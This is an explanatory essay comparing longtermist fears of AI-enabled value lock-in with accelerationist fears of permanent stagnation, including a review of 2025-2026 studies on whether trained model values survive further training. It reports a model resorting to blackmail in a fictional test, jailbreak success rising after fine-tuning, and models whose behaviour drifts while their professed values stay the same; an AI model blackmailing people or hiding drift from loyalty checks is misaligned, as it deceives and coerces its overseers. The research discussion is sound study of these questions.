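# Fears of permanently bad values and of permanent stagnation among longtermists and accelerationists

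## The two fears and the premise they may share

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Accelerationism, as people in the technology industry now use the word, is the view that technological progress, including in artificial intelligence, should go faster and that governments should restrain it less. Writers in both camps fear that civilisation could take an irreversible wrong turn. Many longtermists fear that a group or a machine will use advanced AI to make bad values or institutions permanent. Many accelerationists fear that regulation and central control will permanently stop technological progress. The two camps are mostly opponents, and each tends to see the other's remedy as a likely cause of the disaster it fears. Many accelerationists think a world body strong enough to hold back dangerous AI would end progress. An unrestrained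 race to build AI worries many longtermists because the winner could gain lasting control over the future.

### Who the longtermists are

The case for longtermism starts from how long civilisation could last. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) puts the possible span at millions of years for life on Earth and trillions for life in space. If civilisation lasts anything like that long, almost everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, and even a small lasting influence on their lives would matter a great deal.

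Three philosophers who worked at Oxford did most to develop the idea. Nick Bostrom supplied much of its vocabulary, including "existential risk". William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, which looks for ways to do the most good with money and careers, brought longtermism to a wide public with his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Toby Ord wrote the standard book on existential risk, *The Precipice* (2020), which defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential. He describes that loss as getting locked into a bad set of futures: a world without humans, a world where civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, or a dystopia that nobody can undo. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he called one such dystopia, in which a totalitarian regime has gained global power, a "world in chains".

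Longtermists disagree about how much weight the dystopias deserve. Many put extinction first because they think other effects of present actions will "wash out" over thousands of years. MacAskill argues against them in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. The variance measures how widely possible futures differ in how good they would be, and he thinks it will fall because events before 2100 will rule some of them out. He attributes most of the fall to things other than extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgement, and he is not confident that the events behind it will happen.

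He mainly has in mind the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Dictators die and their successors change course, but AGI might remove that limit by enforcing a ruler's wishes or a constitution indefinitely.

### Who gets called an accelerationist

The accelerationists are a much looser group. The best-known online form, effective accelerationism or e/acc, began on Twitter in May 2022 with an announcement by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports mixed reactions, with several users asking what e/acc was and the political scientist Samo Burja sighing that "accelerationism" had become a buzzword.

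That July Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the second author also pseudonymous, set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from physics that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive products of that tendency, which people should help along. They base their case against regulation on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. As they state it, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They apply this to firms, states and technologies, arguing that a society that allows many different experiments adapts quickly, and that planners who want control tend to suppress differences because a more uniform society is easier to steer. Fisher's theorem is about inherited differences between organisms, so applying it to firms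 and states is an analogy, and a reader can accept the point about variety without accepting that thermodynamics favours it.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) explicitly declares a belief in accelerationism and lists Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints". He names stagnation, central planning and the precautionary principle as enemies, and describes a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society about technology under labels that include "existential risk". But he insists that the machines work for us, whereas Jezos and bayeslord profess no particular allegiance to biological life and expect intelligence to move to other materials in order to reach the stars.

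Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, belongs to the group only loosely. He has long complained that acceleration has failed to happen, including in "The End of the Future", a 2011 essay for National Review. More recently, in a remark quoted in The New World's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, he described a one-world state as another "bad singularity" alongside the usual existential risks. The economists and writers who study progress are milder still. Tyler Cowen's 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* made the slowdown a popular topic, and he and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison later gave the name "progress studies" to the study of what made growth fast and how to restore it. Many people in that field would reject the label "accelerationist".

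Few of these writers talk about "lock-in". The word doesn't appear in Andreessen's manifesto or the e/acc notes, which discuss stagnation, "vetocracy" and "static equilibrium". Describing their fear in longtermist terms could therefore overstate what they believe, because someone can hate stagnation for the harm it does each year without thinking it would last forever.

### What "lock-in" means

Longtermists do not agree on a definition. Ord applies the term to a point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change", but this leaves unclear who would be doing the changing.

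Suppose a ruler takes over the whole world with the help of loyal AI systems, stops ageing, and decrees that everyone must follow one religion. The ruler could lift the decree tomorrow but will never want to, and the subjects have almost no way to change it. Whether Ord's definition covers this case depends on whose options count, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject the definition for that reason. The difficulty gets worse if the ruler can design the subjects to love the decree, because then the only thing stopping them from rebelling is that they would never want to.

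Their own definition depends on how predictable the outcome is. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability after it. The probabilities are those an imaginary, extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still being unable to predict things like the weather. By this definition, the ruler's victory locked in the world's religion, even though one person could still reverse the decree, because many creeds or none might have prevailed before the victory and only one was likely afterwards.

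They also define the case that worries them most, global value lock-in. Before it, powerful actors might come to adopt many different values. After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and any of them is very unlikely ever to adopt values from outside it. They count any such condition that lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is, even if it ends before civilisation does.

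MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows but still finds "lock-in" an awkward term. It suggests that people cannot leave a situation, whereas he regards people who could leave but will not as a central case. He also sees no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary historical influence, since nobody has specified how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which applies to an effect that could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently. The effect must also last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifetime, and change how valuable we should think the future is, even very far out.

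MacAskill's concept also covers cases where no particular outcome is locked in. If the ruler in the story were capricious and imposed a new religion every few decades, none would be locked in, because even the well-informed observer could not say which one would hold in a thousand years. But if a kinder rival nearly won the original struggle, the ruler's victory may still have made the whole future predictably worse, which is enough for the concept to apply. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the creation of superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend. The winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but which country won could still matter in the long run.

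Lock-in is not bad by definition. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that their wording does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions from the settled view of a society that has reflected for ages and remains open to changing its mind. They also think some things, such as basic human rights, may be worth making permanent, and that some stability may be necessary to keep worse values from being locked in later.

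Their definition is more practical than Ord's or MacAskill's for comparing the two camps, because the "feature" in it can be the level of technology as easily as a religion. A permanent halt or near-halt in technological or economic progress can be called stagnation lock-in, and one can then ask how likely it is, all things considered, that this ever changes, just as one would ask about a tyranny.

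### Three things people mean by stagnation

"Stagnation" often just means slower growth. In his 2011 essay, quoted in Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel*, Thiel reasoned that real scientific and technological progress ought to make people richer, so weak economic gains are a sign of weak progress. He allowed that other factors might offset this link. Over two centuries, an economy that grows by 2% a year becomes about 52 times larger, while one that grows by 1% becomes only about seven times larger. But the slower economy eventually reaches any level that the faster one reaches, so slower growth is a delay and has no obvious place in an argument about permanence.

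Other complaints are about a single technology that has stopped advancing. Thiel's most literal example is speed. In a passage reproduced in *Whither Hence?* (2011), he wrote that ships, railways, cars and aircraft made travel faster for centuries, but "we are no longer moving faster". Concorde made its last flight in 2003, and no other supersonic airliner has carried paying passengers since. Computing, meanwhile, advanced quickly. *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* quotes a debate with Andreessen in which Thiel remarked that an iPhone has as much computing power as the Apollo missions had, and that people use it to throw angry birds at pigs. The joke depends on computing having advanced enormously while other fields stood still, so it can't be evidence that everything has stopped.

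Andreessen's main example is nuclear power. He recalls President Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and he blames the precautionary principle for what he considers perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. Yet he also writes that we can build the plants now, "anytime we decide we want to", so by his own account even the most damaging halt in recent history is reversible.

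The sense of stagnation that matters for permanence is a halt in all progress. Jezos and bayeslord mean something like this when they warn that holding humanity in its present state, in a static equilibrium, is a recipe for catastrophic failure. A society could stop early, with most possible inventions unmade, or it could stop because it had discovered nearly everything it could, a hypothetical point that Bostrom calls technological maturity. Longtermists take technological maturity seriously, partly because it would remove a major source of upheaval, new inventions that could unseat whoever was in charge. Andreessen believes that the upward spiral of technology and markets never ends, so his view rules out such a point.

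Evidence of stagnation in one of these senses is weak evidence of it in the others. Disappointing wage figures and grounded supersonic jets are real grievances, but for civilisation never to advance again, something would also have to keep every country and every field from restarting.

### Bostrom had listed both fears by 2013

Longtermists did not need accelerationists to tell them about permanent stagnation. Bostrom's paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* appeared in the journal Global Policy in 2013, nine years before e/acc. In it he divided existential risks into four classes:

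| Class | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them for good |

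Bostrom included three outcomes under permanent stagnation: a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, and a plateau, where progress levels off far below maturity. The plateau is very close to what accelerationists fear. Bostrom defined the class by its outcome, so a plateau caused by regulators would belong in it as much as one caused by exhausted resources or a loss of interest. Ord's later grouping into extinction, collapse and dystopia has no separate category for stagnation, and a comfortable, free society that simply stopped inventing fits poorly under "dystopia". That may be one reason accelerationists do not recognise their worry in longtermist writing.

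Bostrom's scheme, however, distinguishes permanent stagnation from flawed realisation by whether humanity ever reaches technological maturity, so bad values can lead to either. A world tyranny would be a flawed realisation if it completed the development of technology and put it to terrible use, but permanent stagnation if it banned research in its first year.

A tyranny might have good reason to impose such a ban. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that an institution determined never to change its values could halt technological and social progress so that no new situation ever put those values in doubt. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because that much stability is compatible with complete stagnation. But a civilisation that stops too early may be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Both fears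 could therefore come true in the same world, with stagnation protecting the tyranny's values.

### The irreversibility premise

Treating either fear as a fear of something permanent requires accepting three claims, which together make up the irreversibility premise. They are that a state with almost no way out is possible, that society could enter such a state this century, and that choices people make now decide which such state it is. A person can hold any one of these claims while doubting the rest.

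History counts against the claim that such a state is possible, since no empire or creed has yet held the whole world, let alone kept it. MacAskill answers by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably during the spin but still ends in one slot. The analogy shows that past change does not rule out a permanent final state, but it cannot show that history has one. To show that, longtermists would need to explain what would keep a society from changing, and accelerationists would need to explain what would keep technological progress from ever restarting.

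Even if such states exist, they may be far off. Finnveden and his co-authors give a general argument that society will end up in one, because if there is some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, society is close to certain to enter one over a long enough period. This argument doesn't establish when that would happen. MacAskill arrives at a date by assuming that AGI is reasonably likely to arrive within our lifetimes and to set off explosive technological development, so that society makes the relevant inventions within years or decades. Anyone who expects AGI to come much later, or to change things slowly, has little reason to think that this century is special.

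The claim about choice is the one that gives people a reason to act, and longtermists differ over it. MacAskill's concept of persistent path-dependence includes it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expressly decline to argue for it. They allow that almost nobody might want to build an institution that its own founders could never change, and that most people might reach similar views about what is good after enough thought. In that case society could settle permanently, but in much the same place whatever anyone does today.

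Accelerationist texts fit the premise less well than their alarmed tone suggests. Jezos and bayeslord hold that, on a long enough timescale, an adaptive system will outperform a static one. If they are right, a stagnant society eventually loses to more adaptive neighbours, and stagnation can be permanent only if no neighbours are left. Andreessen writes that societies grow or die, and that stagnation leads to infighting, collapse and ultimately death, so he is not describing a stable state. He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch on the future being open, a view most longtermists would readily accept. His objection to slowing AI does not depend on permanence. He believes that any deceleration will cause deaths that AI would have prevented, so he would consider even a temporary ten-year delay a disaster.

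## How AGI could hold values fixed

Rulers who wanted their values to last forever have always had to rely on people, who die, misread instructions, change their minds and sometimes turn on their employers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could replace people in every role where this has mattered. Assuming AGI exists, they argue that a rich and determined group could use it to preserve a detailed record of the group's values without losing any information. The group could then staff an institution with AI systems that competently pursue those values until something outside stops them or those values require them to stop. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up and arm such an institution, it could last for at least millions of years.

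The values could be almost anything. The institution might keep all major decisions democratic, enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, protect one religion's standing, or do whatever some group of people would have wanted. The argument requires AGI, but not AI that is smarter than people.

### Storing values in minds

Writing is a poor way to preserve values, because a text settles only the cases its writers thought to cover. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral problem created by a new technology, since they did not record enough of their views. Later readers have to fill the gaps, and their readings can move far from what the writers meant.

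A stored mind could answer new questions. It might be a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to think as a particular person does, though Finnveden and his co-authors expect purpose-built AI systems to come sooner. The founders could discuss odd cases with such a system at length until it understood what they meant by "democracy" or "reverence". They could also give it a huge amount of data about themselves, so it could later predict what they would have said. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means.

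Engineers already know most of what is needed to keep the record intact. A computer would store the mind as a long string of digits. If several machines hold the same string and a digit flips on one of them, it can be corrected to match the majority. More efficient codes give the same protection with less extra storage. The noisy-channel theorem, a result in information theory, implies that for long messages the chance of an error can be made as small as one likes with a fixed proportion of extra storage.

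The computation that runs the mind also needs protection, because a mistake at one step can spoil every later one. The simplest method is to perform each step on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common result. The hardware required grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a computation with a billion billion steps needs only twice as much hardware as one with a billion.

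These methods deal with small faults that affect one component at a time. A meteor that hits a data centre damages all the data in it at once, and no code can help with that. Keeping copies in many places and replacing any that are lost protects against such accidents. Only a simultaneous worldwide accident or deliberate erasure could then destroy the record.

### A vote among copies

The founders could apply the same method to judgement by putting each hard case to several copies of the stored judge and following the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of getting a case wrong, independently of the others. A majority of three copies is wrong only if at least two err, which has a probability of about 0.0003 (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). With five copies, at least three would have to err, and the probability falls to about 0.00001.

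The independence assumption does nearly all the work here. Suppose instead that one case in 1,000 contains an argument that misleads every copy, and that the copies otherwise err separately, at a rate that keeps each one's total at 1%. The results are very different:

| Copies voting | Chance of a wrong majority if errors are independent | Chance if a tenth of each copy's errors are shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
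| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |
| 9 | 0.00000001 | 0.0010 |

With five voters, the shared flaw makes a wrong verdict about 100 times more likely. Adding voters barely helps, and even a million could not bring the chance below one in 1,000.

Identical minds given the same briefing will tend to make the same mistake, so the perfect copying that protects the record also makes a vote among the copies less reliable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise this limit. They recommend voting only against drift that is "effectively random", with voters who have slightly different backgrounds. The institution could give each copy the evidence and arguments in a different order, and let some copies advise on what the others should hear. If the verdict depended on the order, the institution would have reason to doubt it.

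This would catch many errors caused by the briefing, but not a flaw in the original mind that appears whatever briefing it receives. A similar problem affects security. The authors' main uncertainty about defending such an institution is whether a hack could do worldwide damage in a centralised world that it would not do in a more divided one.

However, a wrong verdict need not be permanent. If the institution leaves the stored original unchanged, a fresh copy without any memory of the mistake will judge the next case. The dangerous verdicts are those that authorise changes to the original or to the rules for consulting it.

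### Loyal staff who never retire

In this scheme, other AI systems carry out the judge's decisions, which raises the problem of alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and his co-authors say that a system should be good at furthering the institution's goal and should fail only by accident, never by trying to undermine the institution. They accept that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this.

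They argue, though, that alignment would be easier for a group that already dominated the world. It could forbid rival AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive, and its engineers could study them for as long as they liked. An imperfect match might also be good enough, since founders could reasonably prefer a permanent system that mostly shares their values over an endless line of human heirs. They expect misaligned AI to end up in charge if people build AGI widely without solving alignment, so a failure to solve it would probably not leave ordinary human politics in place.

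Even a well-aligned system's values might drift. Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but it can't prevent a correctly running program from changing its values as it learns. In people, values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AI systems are similar, learning a new fact could occasionally shift what they care about. A system's understanding of the concepts in its goals may also change. For example, a system ordered to protect "the nation" might learn enough law and history to conclude that the nation isn't what its founders had in mind.

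The paper's main defence against changing values is to return AI systems to an earlier state. For any important or unfamiliar decision, the institution would start up a completely reset copy of the judge and tell it only what it needed to know. Workers whose tasks needed little context could be returned to a tested state just as often. Workers that needed long experience would have supervisors with less of it, which might not understand every decision but could block a disastrous one. Treating human minds this way would be seriously wrong, and treating AI minds this way might be too, but the paper notes that an unscrupulous ruler might do it anyway.

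Such an institution would lack several of the weaknesses that have changed or destroyed past states, including ageing. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Both can be true, since most dictators lose power in some other way before old age removes them. So a longer life would probably be of little use to a ruler who could not also prevent coups.

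Loyal AI would help more in preventing coups. Many coups succeed because soldiers or security forces join in or stand aside, and that could not happen if aligned systems did those jobs. Rebels would then have to defeat a regime whose supporters all stayed loyal. To show that the regime could stop them, the paper considers assigning an AI watcher to every person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. The case therefore depends on computing becoming much cheaper or the world much richer, and the paper predicts that AGI will bring both. It also suggests that far less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the regime kept control of major weapons and of travel into space. Foreign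 rivals would still need to be absent or too weak to interfere.

The authors consider the arguments about storage and defence solid and the ones about alignment and drift somewhat less certain. They know of no specific, credible objection to total stability, but they admit that they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. Alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they consider the arguments robust enough to support a probability of at least 20% that this is feasible.

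These judgements are about what people could build. The authors say much less about whether anyone will, so a reader could accept every engineering step and still think the outcome improbable. The authors do suggest that a very rich society could afford a great deal of stability, and that getting powerful actors to agree would be a larger obstacle than the cost.

### Other ways for values to last

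MacAskill accepts this argument and adds several mechanisms that do not depend on a carefully designed institution. One is that the same individuals might stay alive. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a regime may not be stable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could come into conflict, each pursuing its own happiness. This is one reason they prefer AI designed for the job.

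People could also keep values fixed by designing their successors to hold them. Most minds that people create after AGI will probably be artificial, and their makers will be able to choose what those minds want. Parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A ruler who designed subjects to love the regime would not need to watch them, and MacAskill thinks a future dictatorship is more likely to have subjects like these than ones who secretly resent it.

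A generation that designs its successors could also hold values fixed without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral views improve in the same way, a generation that gave all its successors its own views would end that process, perhaps while believing it was acting responsibly.

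People may also learn to edit their own minds. A religious believer could choose to make their faith immune to any evidence, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. Social pressure might lead ordinary people to do something similar with beliefs their community considers unacceptable to doubt. The most durable changes would include a desire to keep them. For example, someone who chose to want to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting it, would have no motive to undo the choice.

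The settlement of space could preserve a distribution of power even if nobody intended this. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds one can keep it indefinitely, and the first allocation largely determines the final one, even if owners later trade or give away some systems. A first-come, first-served rule would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could happen soon after AGI, because sending small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy at nearly the speed of light would probably take no more energy than the sun gives off in minutes or hours.

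On Earth, advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, have always been temporary. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on defence staying easier than attack until technological maturity. Even then, a lasting advantage for defenders would fix who owns what, but the owners could still change their minds.

These mechanisms can reinforce one another, and MacAskill adds that a short period of secure power could be used to arrange a longer one.

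### Hanson's objection

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's book, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objects that living forever does not make anyone's values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and individual people change their values within a single lifetime. Software is immortal in the same sense as AGI would be, but its values often change too, and it "consistently rots". Some people expect AGI to keep its values in a separate module that learning never changes, but Hanson sees many good reasons to doubt this.

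Much of this is compatible with the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*. The paper also treats it as uncertain whether values will sit in a separate module, and proposes constant resets for that reason. The comparison with firms and nations is weaker than it looks, because these are made up of people who leave, die and have plans of their own, and a company cannot restore its founding staff from a backup to review this year's decisions.

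Software rot is a better objection. An old program usually stops being useful because the machines, data and user needs around it have changed, even though the file is intact. Similarly, a stored judge could keep its original values perfectly and still know nothing about the world it had to judge. The more the world had changed, the more the judge would have to learn to judge sensibly, and that learning might make its values drift. The institution would have to accept less certainty that its judges were faithful in order to have well-informed ones. Resets and differently briefed copies ease this tradeoff but do not remove it.

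Hanson also doubts that any power with stable values would gain control of the world. The only scenario he finds remotely adequate is "foom", in which a single AI rapidly improves itself until it surpasses everyone else combined, and he considers that unlikely. MacAskill relies less on foom in his 2025 essay. He still expects an explosion in AI capabilities to leave one country or alliance far ahead, but he also describes rival countries signing treaties that AI systems on both sides would enforce. Such a treaty could fix a set of rules without one side winning, provided that each country could verify what the other's AI systems would do.

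### What further training does to the values of current models

AI developers can already test one small part of this argument. Training gives today's language models something like values, at least in the sense of consistent opinions and rules of conduct. Researchers can then train a model on something else and see what remains. So far the results are mixed. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) review earlier work in *It's Just a Small Weapon* and call it "unclear" whether a trained character survives further reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In their own experiments, they rewarded models for breaking learned rules. Some of the trained character survived, but the models still learned the forbidden behaviour.

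Some models' values appear stable only because nothing has acted to change them. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that models took on topics such as immigration and abortion. Fine-tuning on example answers set those positions quickly. In one model, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. The next stage, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed little because both answers in a typical pair expressed almost the same values. When the researchers built pairs whose answers expressed different values, the models' values changed.

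How well a learned preference lasts also depends on the method used to remove it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave versions of one model political leanings of varying strength and then tried to remove them. A second round of fine-tuning on a balanced set of example answers could remove the leanings, however strong they were. Training on balanced pairs of answers changed the leanings little. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not bring the most partisan versions back to the middle with any mixture of data.

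Early training also had effects that did not show in the models' final opinions. When two models gave similar answers, the one that had held a clear preference from the beginning was generally harder to sway with prompts. When Liu and colleagues used a partisan model to label mathematics and common-sense questions, smaller models trained on those labels adopted some of its political preferences. This is a small, present-day version of MacAskill's designed successors, except that the preferences pass on even if nobody intends it.

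In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a model's trained values were much more fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues first trained the model on 190 million tokens, or word fragments, of documents about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which obeying the charter also made the most money. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured profit cut this to 13%, although in conversation the altered model could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose profit.

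The scheme in *AGI and Lock-in* depends on tests that can detect drift. In this experiment the drift was large while the model's professed values hardly changed, so an institution that checks its AI systems' loyalty only by questioning them could miss such drift. *AGI and Lock-in* also describes testing a system's behaviour and reading its internal workings, and the experiment gives a good reason to insist on both.

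Other researchers have found more lasting effects from training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic trained a model on documents about the company's written constitution for its AI and on stories about AI systems behaving well. In a fictional test, the model then resorted to blackmail in 19% of cases, down from 65%. They found that alignment gains from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

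In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and then trained it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not gone through any reinforcement learning. A large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might therefore have had the same effect. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

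When a model acquires its values may also affect how well they last. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from the first and largest phase of training is far more robust. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models with different histories on 60,000 chemistry examples that had nothing to do with values. All of them became less aligned, though those that had learned their values from the start of training remained more aligned than the rest. Whatever their history, the models also became much more vulnerable to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's rules, and the success rate of one such attack rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought that rate back to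 about 2% and reversed most of the other losses.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a mathematical analysis, fits this pattern. It implies that strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models are both easier to reverse, and that a once-aligned model can relearn the behaviour faster than it first learned it. Together, the experiments suggest that a model's values tend to weaken under unrelated or hostile training, but that someone who has kept the original data, as the kind of institution Finnveden and his co-authors describe would have, can repair much of the damage.

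Even so, these results provide very little evidence about whether values would last for centuries. The researchers changed the models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, whereas a stored judge's weights are meant to stay unchanged. The experiments are therefore relevant only to the working systems that have to keep learning. They also measure the change from one training run, under pressure that the researchers chose. Nobody knows how many such runs a century would include or what pressures the systems would face, so we can't convert a fall from 90% to 13% into a yearly chance that an institution abandons its values. Most of these studies also used models much weaker than the AGI that the argument assumes.

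### Stopping thought in order to stop drift

Moral convergence, in which most thinkers reach similar views after enough reflection, is a different kind of challenge to the claim that almost any values could last. It might happen because there are moral truths to find, or because thinkers everywhere see reasons to compromise with others who reason as they do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think convergence is possible, and they concede that their claim would then hold only for institutions that refused to pursue some philosophical questions. They hope such institutions would be rare.

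But such a refusal is easy to imagine, and it might work. Values that people would reject after examining them can last as long as nobody examines them. The institution could train weaker AI systems to recognise any argument that reliably unsettled its judges and keep the judges from seeing it. It could settle any case that depended on such an argument by choosing a mediocre but safe option. If it had enough power, it could also stop everyone else from investigating such ideas, in case they spread.

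A further step would be to halt technology, so that no new situation ever tests the founders' values. The paper does not treat technological progress alone as very likely to cause drift, but judges in an unchanging world would have almost nothing new to learn. Stagnation would also prevent Hanson's software rot, because an old program's surroundings would stay the same.

The institution might have a more practical reason to hold back AI in particular. Because it had chosen its own systems for stable goals, they might be less capable than the best that anyone could build. Better AI in other hands would threaten its control, so it would have to watch the rest of the world closely enough to stop anyone from building AI more capable than its own. The wish to protect a set of values would then lead directly to the halt that accelerationists fear.

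A ruler could escape the disruption that inventions cause by stopping research or by racing to technological maturity. The explosive development that MacAskill expects from AGI would speed this race, but the ruler would have to keep control through a burst of new weapons, ideologies and kinds of mind, any of which might end the regime. Banning research early would avoid those risks but forgo the wealth and security that the inventions would have brought. A ruler who cared about little except keeping one set of values intact might well accept that loss.

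## How AI could narrow beliefs and research without anyone deciding it

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that would preserve its founders' values on purpose, but values might also become fixed by accident. Language models learn from what people write. Millions of people then ask those models for advice and explanations, and adopt some of the views they read. Developers train the next models on what these people write and which answers they prefer, and the cycle repeats. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review of the evidence, gives two reasons why this could make people more alike: models reproduce the dominant styles in their training data, and people in very different settings increasingly rely on the same models.

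Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim about where the cycle leads. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, they propose that it will eventually bring a population to false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. The result might resemble the old belief that the sun goes round the earth or, on moral questions, the acceptance of slavery. If the hypothesis is right, one process could both lock in a society's values and stall its inquiry, without a dictator or a regulator.

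### Counting the same evidence twice

In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system all try to estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and tells the AI their current estimate and how confident they are in it. The AI combines these reports and broadcasts the result, and everyone merges it with their own evidence.

In the model, the AI's estimate already includes what each person told it earlier. People overlook this and become more confident when the AI agrees with them, as would be reasonable if it were an independent source. They therefore count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and broadcasts it again.

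The effect depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's report and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. With N participants, including the AI, each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is 1 or less, new measurements keep enough influence for everyone to reach the right answer. If it is more than 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially and outweighs the new evidence, which accumulates at a steady rate. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has zero probability of converging on the true value. In their numerical tests, groups found the truth when the product was 0.9, and all 15 groups settled on a wrong value when it was 1.1.

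With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. But a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is not necessarily far above it, because people tend to give each member of a large group less weight. The researchers point out that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends.

The theorem shows that the group will end up wrong, but it doesn't show that the error will be large. The group's final belief depends mostly on the earliest measurements, which the model assumes are unbiased and independent. In a large group, most of the early errors would cancel out, and the group could settle very close to the truth. It would end up with something like geocentrism only if most people started with the same bias, much as a vote among identical AI judges would fail to correct a flaw they all share.

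The false belief also lasts only as long as the trust does. Qiu and colleagues extend their theorem to trust that changes over time, but only if the product always stays above 1. If the product is 1.1, the group has counted its first measurements nearly 14,000 times after 100 trips. If it then fell to 0.9, the same equations imply that about 90 more trips would undo this, and everyone's own measurements would start to dominate again. Recovery is this easy partly because people in the model have a perfect record of their own evidence. Real people rarely know what they would have believed without advice, so they might recover more slowly or not at all.

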